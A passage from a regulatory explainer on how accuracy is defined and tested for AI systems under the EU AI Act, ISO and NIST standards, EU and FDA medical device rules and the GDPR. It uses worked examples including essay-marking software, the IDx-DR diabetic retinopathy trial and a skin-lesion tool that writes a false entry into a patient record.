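| With what pass mark | At least 90% within five points in every group; at most 0.3% wrongly failed | Threshold fixed in advance (Article 9(8)) at an "appropriate" level (Article 15(1)) |
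| For how long | A new test for each exam session | "Throughout their lifecycle" (Article 15(1)), with no set interval |

The program described above would fail this test twice, on second-language writers and on wrongful fails.

### When the system runs on a general-purpose model

The essay company may pay for access to another company's large language model and add marking instructions, a scoring scheme and a screen for teachers. The AI Act treats the model and the finished system separately. The company that sells the essay program is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the accuracy requirement in full, even if it had no influence on how the model was trained.

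The developer of a general-purpose model has different duties under Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 adds evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Neither article sets a level of accuracy, which would be hard to do because accuracy in the Act means doing the intended task, and a general-purpose model has no single task.

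The essay company therefore has to test its own product, with its own instructions and scoring scheme, on the kind of essays that schools will submit. A language model's high score on a published exam benchmark does not fulfil this duty.

The essay company will need the developer's help. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, specifies more closely what that help involves: the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the essay company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A sensible agreement would require the developer to give notice before changing the model, since an update could change how the program marks essays without the essay company knowing why.

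Instead of buying a marking program, a school might have an ordinary chatbot mark its essays and use the results. Under Article 25(1), someone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the school could become responsible for the system's accuracy. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The amendments also allow authorities to fine companies that breach these duties to cooperate.

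Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards of their own. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### How technical standards define accuracy

Providers who want a more exact definition usually turn to international standards or to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The ISO 5725 series covers measurement methods, ISO/IEC 25059 covers the quality of AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers machine learning classifiers. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

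| Document | What accuracy means | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 5725 | Closeness of a result to an accepted reference value, made up of trueness and precision | Repeated measurements, with separate estimates of the two parts |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Uses "functional correctness": how far a system gives correct results | A shared vocabulary for specifying and measuring quality |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Classification accuracy, as one metric among many | Consistent methods for measuring and reporting classification results |
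| NIST framework | Closeness of results to values that are true or accepted as true | Realistic test sets, documented methods and attention to how people and AI work together |

None of these documents sets a general pass mark.

ISO 5725 comes from laboratory measurement, but it suits systems that can give different answers to the same input. Suppose examiners have agreed that an essay deserves 60, and a program marks it five times, giving 66, 67, 65, 66 and 66. In ISO 5725's terms, the program has good precision, because the results are close together, and poor trueness, because their average is six points too high. Another program gives 50, 70, 55, 65 and 60. Its trueness on this essay is perfect, because the average is 60, but its precision is poor, so each pupil's mark depends heavily on luck. The company could correct the first program by subtracting six points, if the error is the same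 for all essays, but it has no equally simple remedy for the second.

"Precision" in this sense is unrelated to the machine learning metric of the same name, so a test report that gives "precision: 95%" should specify which sense applies.

ISO/IEC 25059 is closest to the AI Act. It adapts a definition from ordinary software, where a correct program should give the right result every time, and notes that machine learning systems usually do not do this in all circumstances. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also treat accuracy in the Act as a broad term for performance or functional correctness. But a provider who adopts this definition still has to choose a metric.

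ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more useful for that step, though it was written for systems that sort cases into classes, such as pass and fail. Marks out of 100 need other metrics, such as the average distance from the examiners' mark. The specification's successor, ISO/IEC 4213, will also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, still listed ISO/IEC 4213 as under development, along with a new edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which was first published in 2023.

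NIST published more specific guidance in early 2026. Its draft AI 800-2 covers how to run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. Its report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The second is closer to what the AI Act requires, since schools will submit essays that were not in the test.

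European standards may borrow from these documents, but the European Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on an international standard only if its definitions and aims are compatible with the Act. If a harmonised standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

### Where the European accuracy standard stands

CEN and CENELEC originally covered accuracy and robustness in one document, Part 2 of a series called *AI trustworthiness framework*. The comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, which is adopting the same text. CEN and CENELEC have since separated the two subjects. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

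The project pages give no reason for the change, but it was probably made to match the Commission's request, which lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as five separate items. By July 2026 Portail Qualité was listing Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. With the two new projects, the series has one part for each item, in the same order.

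Because of the renumbering, the draft that DIN lists for January 2027 is easy to mistake for the accuracy standard. DIN still gives its title as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract now describes requirements for transparency, so a provider who orders it will probably receive the transparency standard. DIN does not yet list a draft of the accuracy part. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts, says the accuracy part is planned to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector.

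The accuracy standard will almost certainly be late. In October 2025 the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted "exceptional measures" to have the Act's main standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), these included a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it or replace it, as it did with its first request in 2025.

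The request leaves more room for numerical levels than many providers may expect. The standards must require providers to choose, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels. "Where justified", they must also establish metrics for measuring the accuracy of certain kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". If the finished standard lets providers set those levels, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the Commission will have to decide whether the standard meets the request.

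More specialised standards are also being developed, including prEN 18281 for computer vision and ISO/IEC 23282 for language processing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that such standards will settle which errors matter most in a particular use.

Once the accuracy standard appears, providers should first read its Annex Z, which has to show which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act and which requirements the standard does not cover. As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard published for the Act.

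### When the duty starts to apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, partly because these standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as the essay program, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A system put on the market before the date the requirements start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

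For regulated products, the extent of the duty is not yet settled. The Commission may limit the application of Article 15 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The amendments also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

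The missing accuracy standard also affects who checks some products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without standards or specifications that cover accuracy, the manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

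### Who should decide what is accurate enough

The main argument for open wording is that one law covers very different systems. A level of accuracy that is tolerable for an essay-grading program with human review could be dangerously low for software that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. Technology also changes, and Parliament would find it hard to keep a table of minimum scores up to date.

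Openly worded requirements must still be precise enough to apply without a standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that, under the EU's approach to product law, providers and authorities should be able to assess compliance even when no standard exists. They think this is much harder for AI than for lifts or machinery, because AI models are statistical and evaluating their performance involves value judgements.

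For example, if the company sets the essay program to fail essays less readily, fewer pupils fail wrongly but more weak essays pass. An engineer can calculate how many pupils fall into each group at each setting, but not how many wrongful passes are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful fail. Standards committees have no special authority on that question. They consist of technical experts in private organisations, and people affected by the systems have little say in their decisions.

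Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It also alleged that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes to be published. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality rules cover all ongoing standards projects.

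In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission pointed to its own supervision. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. But it maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

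The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and the standards undergo meaningful review. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

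The Commission's distinction between legal and technical content is hard to apply to accuracy, because the tolerable rate of wrongful fails is both a legal and a technical question. The critics' position also has a problem, because if a standard leaves the level open, each provider chooses its own and records it in technical documentation that authorities can demand but the public normally can't see. More open committees would not change this unless they also set levels. If the Commission issued guidelines for particular uses, such as exam marking, a body that answers to the European Parliament would make the choice.

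The Act provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues published their analysis in April 2026, there were none on the appropriate level of accuracy and no relevant case law. They also found it unclear whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still cited the late arrival of guidance as a reason for postponing the rules. They set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product laws, but none for guidelines on Article 15.

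## What medical device rules count as adequate performance

Medical device laws do not set a general minimum score either. But regulators have judged diagnostic tests for decades and have developed detailed expectations about the evidence manufacturers should submit.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

The EU has two main medical device laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products such as software that reads scans or photographs. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on bodily samples such as blood or tissue, including software that interprets them.

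Under both laws, manufacturers of diagnostic software need three kinds of evidence. Suppose an app measures how irregular a mole's outline is and warns the user if it is very irregular. The manufacturer needs evidence that irregular outlines are associated with melanoma, which it may find in published research. EU guidance calls this a valid clinical association, and the IVDR calls it scientific validity. The manufacturer must also show analytical performance, meaning that the software measures the outline correctly from a photograph, and clinical performance, meaning that the app's warnings match the actual diagnosis in the people who will use it.

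Good results in one layer do not make up for a failure in another. An app could measure the outlines of moles perfectly and still be useless because outlines had nothing to do with cancer. It could also work well in a dermatology clinic but badly at home, where the light is poor and most moles are harmless.

Neural networks make these layers harder to separate. A network trained on photographs labelled "melanoma" or "harmless" may classify a new photograph without measuring any feature that a doctor could name. Its maker then can't look up a link between feature and disease in the literature, and has to rely more on the clinical study.

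Section 15 of the MDR's Annex I requires diagnostic and measuring devices to have "sufficient" accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose. This wording is no more exact than the AI Act's "appropriate". The manufacturer must also state the limits of accuracy. Section 17 requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. Makers of phone apps must also consider the conditions of use, such as lighting.

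The IVDR is more specific about metrics. Section 9 of its Annex I lists diagnostic sensitivity, diagnostic specificity, positive and negative predictive values and the likelihood ratio as examples of clinical performance. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. The likelihood ratio compares how often people with and without the condition test positive. The permit program would have a likelihood ratio of 9, because it flags 90% of incomplete applications and 10% of complete ones. A manufacturer must cover each of these measures or justify leaving it out, but the IVDR sets no general pass mark for any of them.

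Some of the IVDR's terms are easy to misread. Under analytical performance, it lists accuracy, which it treats as the combination of trueness and precision, as ISO 5725 does. It also lists "analytical sensitivity", which concerns how well a test responds to small amounts of a substance. A blood test with excellent analytical sensitivity can still miss many patients if the substance is not in their blood.

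### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published much more detailed advice on testing AI devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January, describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell such a device. The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority list, but the agency has now made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

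An appendix on performance validation matches metrics to the kind of output:

| Output | Example | Metrics the FDA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Disease detected" | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios |
| Risk group | Low, medium or high risk | Risk before and after the test, likelihood ratios |
| Risk score | A 12% chance of a stroke | Calibration plot, ROC curve (sensitivity against false alarms at each threshold), decision curve analysis |
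| Measurement | An estimate of blood pressure | Average error, and plots of agreement with an accepted method |

The manufacturer should set a performance goal before the study and justify it clinically. It should compare the goal with the end of a 95% confidence interval, as in the permit program's specification. The FDA generally does not accept the estimate alone as the main result.

The FDA also wants the device compared with a clinician, an established device or standard care on the same patients. Otherwise a device tested on easy cases could look better than doctors tested on hard ones.

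Test data should generally come from different clinics than the development data, and developers should not have access to the test data. The draft illustrates why with photographs of melanoma that include a ruler. If dermatologists put rulers beside suspicious moles, a model can learn to recognise rulers instead of melanoma. New photographs from the same clinics would also contain rulers, so the model would still pass the test. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

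Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other things. They need not recruit enough people to prove good performance in a subgroup unless they make a specific claim about it. Readers should therefore check the size of each group, because a device that detects all 15 of 15 cases could still have a true sensitivity of about 80%.

The FDA distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions, such as the same operator and device, from reproducibility, which is agreement when specified conditions change, such as the operator or camera. Some devices cannot be tested this way because repeated radiation would harm patients or what they measure changes constantly. Such testing matters a great deal for a phone app that examines skin, since a slight rotation or change of light may alter the result.

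Some software rejects poor images before analysing them, which can make a device look better than it is. Suppose app A rejects 20 of 100 photographs of melanomas and finds 76 of the other 80, a sensitivity of 95%. App B rejects none and finds 85 of the 100, so it finds more melanomas even though its sensitivity is only 85%. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report how many cases the software rejects and recalculate the result counting every rejected case as an error, which would reduce app A's sensitivity to 76%.

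If a doctor makes the final decision, the software's own score may not be the most important one. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors like those who would use the software interpret images with and without it. The company selling the essay-marking program could use this design to find out whether teachers catch the program's wrongful fails.

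### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and many patients miss the eye examinations that would detect it early. The IDx-DR software analyses retinal photographs taken at a family doctor's practice and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No clinician has to interpret the images. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any medical field.

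*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main evidence. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the end.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had symptoms or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. These conditions were close to those of the intended use.

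The reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Certified photographers used another camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures, and also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show swelling in the retina. Three experienced readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's output, and the majority decided the grade. A patient counted as a case if either eye had macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) or more than mild retinopathy.

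#### What the pass marks were

The paper's abstract and the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, both give the thresholds as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the statistical test used lower values, requiring the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance levels the trial was designed to detect.

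The main estimate of sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The estimate exceeds 85%, but the lower end of the interval does not, so the trial would have failed on the same data if the protocol had required the whole interval to lie above 85%.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, observed | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Sensitivity, planned statistical model | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
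| Specificity, observed | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 86.9% to 93.1% |
| Specificity, corrected for recruitment | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 173 of 238 (72.7%) | Not stated |
| Negative predictive value | 556 of 581 (95.7%) | Not stated |
| Software gave a result | 819 of 852 (96.1%) | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The correction was necessary because the researchers changed how they recruited patients partway through. To find enough people with retinopathy, they began looking for patients with high blood sugar. This raised the share of cases to about 24%, compared with 19% among the 500 analysed patients recruited in the ordinary way.

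Predictive values depend heavily on the share of patients who have the disease. With a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, the positive predictive value would be about 51% in a practice where only 10% of patients have the disease. Roughly half of the practice's referrals would be unnecessary, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity would be the same as in the trial.

Sensitivity also differed between the layers of evidence. A nearly identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the later drop to a stricter reference standard, images taken by novices and a less selected group of patients. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same images as the software, so disease that those images did not show could not count as a miss.

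The reference standard also affected the trial's results. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients, but the expert readers had identified only six of them from photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, though with so few patients the confidence interval for that proportion runs from 60% to 97%. When the reference standard included OCT findings as well, the estimated sensitivity was 85.9%.

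In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly identified only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. These figures help explain why 87% could be adequate, although the doctors examined different patients.

#### The patients without a usable result

The main analysis leaves out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the images of the other 33. The FDA's summary gives the same counts in one place but 35 and 38 in another, so its figures are worth checking against the paper before quoting them.

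In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed that the missing grading would have contradicted the software in all 40 cases. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but both intervals stayed above the values the trial had to rule out, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

Ten of the 33 rejected patients had the disease. If every rejection counts as an error, the worst case that the FDA recommends in its later draft, observed sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83%, and specificity is 556 out of 644, or 86%. But under the product's warnings, doctors should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If every rejection leads to a referral, the ten sick patients are correctly referred and sensitivity rises to 88%. Specificity stays at 86% because referring the 23 healthy patients still counts as an error. A tester therefore has to know what a clinic does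 after a "no result" before deciding whether to count it as an error.

The missing patients were not a random sample. Among them, 48% had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the analysed group. The paper reports no significant difference in race, but a simple comparison of those two shares suggests chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand trials. Some of these patients are missing because of the reading centre, not the software, but results for "all races" are still weaker evidence about a group whose members are missing more often.

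Among the patients it could analyse, the trial found no significant effect of sex, race, ethnicity or site on sensitivity or specificity. With only 198 cases, it could have missed a moderate difference.

#### Consistency and the decision

A separate study tested repeatability and reproducibility. Three operators used two cameras to photograph 24 people ten times each. The software rejected five of the 240 image sets, all from one person. Of the remaining 235 outputs, 234 (99.6%) agreed with the others for the same person. This is strong evidence of consistency, but the study would not reveal a patient whom the software got wrong every time.

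The FDA judged that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. It reasoned that a later screening might catch a missed case because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and that a false alarm mainly leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The same sensitivity might be unacceptable for a disease that can kill within days.

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the FDA also wrote rules, called special controls, for every later device of that type. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, give a confidence interval for each metric, and measure how much the operator and camera affect the output. The special controls set no minimum sensitivity. A competitor would usually have to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, so IDx-DR's results can serve as an informal standard.

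Written as a test specification, the trial looks like this:

| Entry | IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether the software detects more than mild retinopathy or macular oedema in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis |
| What counts as an error | An output that contradicts the reading centre's grading; images the software rejects go in a separate count |
| Over which cases | 900 patients at ten primary care sites, photographed by newly trained staff |
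| By which statistic | Sensitivity and specificity for each patient, with confidence intervals |
| With what pass mark | Rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5% |
| For how long | No fixed period; the evidence covers the locked version with one camera model, and a protocol determines which changes need a new submission |

The restriction to one camera can mean that developers need a new trial when they change the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a trial, with 626 participants, of an already authorised AI for diabetic eye disease that its developers had adapted to a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera's images had lower contrast and showed less of the retina.

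### How the device rules fit with Article 15

In the EU, a product like IDx-DR would fall under both the MDR and the AI Act. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from June 2025, is the official guidance on the overlap, but it is not legally binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of member state representatives, endorsed it.

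MDCG (2025) explains that the AI Act and the device rules apply at the same time, because the device rules cover software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. A notified body must assess all devices in MDR class IIa and above, which includes most diagnostic software, so devices in these classes that use AI are high-risk and subject to Article 15 of the AI Act. Most devices in the lowest class, and those that a hospital makes for its own use under the device laws' exemption, are not high-risk by this route but must still meet the device rules that apply to them. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

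The manufacturer can use one set of technical documentation for both laws and add the AI Act's tests to its existing procedures. The clinical evaluation, in which it assesses the clinical data on its device, can therefore supply much of the evidence for Article 15. MDCG expects the study population to represent the intended patients, equipment and setting well enough for the results to carry over, and the data to help identify groups for whom the model underperforms. A trial like IDx-DR's would supply many of the accuracy figures needed, and the IDx-DR trial set its pass marks in advance, as Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires.

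It would not meet every requirement. The trial enrolled patients over about six months, while Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which a clinical evaluation may not examine. Suppose a device finds 92% of cases in one ethnic group and 84% in another, both better than existing care. The clinical benefits may outweigh the risks for everyone, but the manufacturer would still have to investigate whether the gap reflects a bias in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

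Manufacturers who sell in both markets also have to account for two meanings of "validation". Under the AI Act, developers use validation data to tune a model and testing data to check it independently before release. The FDA's draft uses "validation" for the independent check. A table headed "validation results" may therefore contain results from either the independent check or the data used to tune the model.

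The 2026 amendments left medical devices directly under Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission has a new power to limit that article where a product law already protects people equally well. The MDR's accuracy rules might meet that condition, though they cover bias and results for separate groups less fully than the AI Act does.

A larger change may come from the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device laws. It would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Manufacturers should check its progress before building separate procedures for Article 15.

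### When the device generates text

IDx-DR can give only three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. A chatbot that discusses a patient's symptoms has no fixed set of outputs, and a table of true and false positives has no obvious place for an answer that names the right disease but recommends the wrong dose.

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about this problem at the committee's first meeting, in 2024. The members did not vote on recommendations, but they grouped their advice under performance evaluation before release, risk management, and monitoring after release. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

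In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative devices (FDA, 2026). In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency warns that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA asks 26 questions, some about AI agents.

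The paper's main idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Katten, a law firm, describes two parts, benchmarking outside the clinic and then confirmation in clinical use. Doctors qualify without being tested on every possible patient, so the comparison offers a way to assess a device that can be asked an unlimited range of questions. The weakness is that an exam samples a doctor's knowledge on the assumption that someone who answers the hard questions can also handle the easy ones, while a language model may pass the hard questions and then fail an easy one because the patient worded it strangely. The clinical part would have to look for such failures.

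The FDA would expect more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose errors could do more harm. Software that explains a test result to a doctor would need less evidence than software that orders treatment. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need stronger controls, since patients are less able to recognise a mistake. Software that gives the same answers with the same error rate could therefore be acceptable for doctors but not for patients.

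Some generative tools never face this assessment because they are not devices under US law. Congress excluded certain software that supports health professionals' decisions, as long as it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In revised guidance on this exclusion, the FDA said in January 2026 that it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exclusion depends on what the software does and who uses it, so a tool can qualify without any measured error rate.

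Consumer products can also avoid review if they are limited to general wellness uses. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations based on their data. MedTech Dive reports that the company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by autonomy and consequence but wants the FDA not to apply the framework to software that does not legally count as a device. The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers can ask the agency for feedback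 on a test plan before they run the study, which is worth doing when neither side has settled what counts as an error.

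## Comparing the definitions when several laws apply to one system

Software that examines patients and writes about them can fall under the GDPR, the AI Act and the medical device rules at once. All three require accuracy, but they lead to different test specifications. The table also includes technical standards, which often supply the test methods.

| | What is measured | What counts as an error | Over which cases | By which statistic | With what pass mark | For how long |
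|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | Each statement about a person | A statement that is false for the purpose of the record | Every record, one at a time | None prescribed; counts of false statements and days to correct them are useful | No tolerated error rate; "every reasonable step" to correct | As long as the organisation holds the data |
| **AI Act** | How well the system does its intended task | No definition; the provider works it out from the purpose and risks | The people and settings in the intended purpose, with results for relevant groups | Provider's choice, with reasons | "Appropriate", with a threshold fixed before the test | The system's lifecycle |
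| **Device rules** | Whether the output matches the patient's true condition | An output that contradicts the reference standard | The intended patients, users and conditions of use | Usually sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | "Sufficient" for the intended purpose | The device's lifetime |
| **ISO-type standards** | Closeness to a reference value, or functional correctness | A result that differs from the reference value or correct output | Left to whoever applies the standard | Trueness and precision, or classification metrics | None | No general period |

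The GDPR applies to single statements, while the AI Act and the device rules apply to a product's results over many cases. The AI Act and the device rules are similar enough for one study to serve both. But the AI Act does not use the term "clinical evaluation", as *AI Medical Devices*, an article in the trade magazine COMPAMED, points out, so the manufacturer has to explain which of its clinical results support which requirement of the Act.

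### A cancer history the patient never had

Suppose a hospital buys software that classifies photographs of skin lesions as suspicious or not and adds a report to the patient's record. The manufacturer declares a sensitivity of at least 90% for melanoma and states that at most 0.5% of reports will contain a false statement about the patient. The software correctly classifies a woman's mole as not suspicious, but its report says she had a melanoma removed in 2019, although she has never had cancer.

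The hospital keeps the record to treat the patient, and the sentence is false for that purpose. It breaches the accuracy principle even if every other report is free of errors. The hospital, as controller, has to correct the entry and tell anyone who received it, such as the patient's family doctor.

Under the AI Act, the same report may fall within the error rate that the manufacturer declared. If the software wrote 4,000 reports that year and eight contained a false statement, the error rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 0.4%. The whole interval is below the declared 0.5%, so the woman's report does not by itself show a breach of Article 15, provided that 0.5% was an appropriate level.

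If the manufacturer had declared only sensitivity and specificity, neither figure would reflect the error, because the software classified the mole correctly. The declaration would be incomplete, since the manufacturer also markets the product for writing reports. The GDPR and the MDR already apply, but Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to devices until August 2028.

The manufacturer must report the event to the device authorities if it is a serious incident, which the MDR defines as one that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. If a dermatologist deletes the sentence the same afternoon and nobody could have based a treatment decision on it, the manufacturer probably has nothing to report. The manufacturer must report the event if a surgeon relies on the false history and performs an operation that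 seriously harms the woman. If a colleague notices the mistake and cancels the operation, the manufacturer may still have to report it, because the definition includes harm that might have happened.

This manufacturer should not assume that an error within its declared rate is exempt from individual reporting, because skin photographs fall under the MDR. The MDR's exemption is for expected side effects, and an invented sentence in a medical record is hard to describe as a side effect. The matching exemption in the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests, is for expected erroneous results that the manufacturer has documented and quantified. The manufacturer must then watch for an increase in those results instead of reporting each one.

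The AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For medical devices, paragraph 10 of *Article 73* limits the duty to the fundamental rights category. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidance, manufacturers report harm to health only under the device rules, to avoid duplicate reports.

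A false cancer history might belong in the fundamental rights category, because personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives "privacy violations" as an example of what financial firms would have to report. But Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, states that the infringement must interfere significantly with protected rights on a large scale. If that is right, one false history would not qualify, though a fault that put invented diagnoses into thousands of records might.

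### Accurate records from a failing system

Now suppose that each report accurately states what the software found, for example "automated analysis: no sign of melanoma in this photograph". Over a year, the hospitals that use it follow up 400 patients who turn out to have melanoma. The software flagged 332 of them, a sensitivity of 83%. The 95% interval, about 79% to 86%, lies entirely below the claimed 90%.

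The software missed 68 melanomas, compared with about 40 at the claimed level. The device rules require the manufacturer to investigate and correct the problem, and the AI Act would too once it applies. Any of the 68 misses may also be a serious incident if a late diagnosis harmed the patient or might have.

A data protection officer who compared the 400 reports with the software's log would find no errors. The sentence about a missed melanoma correctly states what the automated analysis found, so it is accurate on the ICO's reading, though perhaps not on Thomas Helbing's wider one. Under either reading, the hospital must add the diagnosis once it has one, because it has to keep the record up to date.

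Data accuracy here depends heavily on the report's wording. If the software had output "harmless mole" instead, the hospital would hold 68 false statements about its patients. The manufacturer could remove most of this problem by changing the report template, even if the software detected no more melanomas than before.

### A procedure for overlapping duties

A company or hospital with several accuracy duties can work through them in four steps:

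1. List each duty, who owes it and from what date. In this case the hospital is the controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act, and the manufacturer owes the main product duties.
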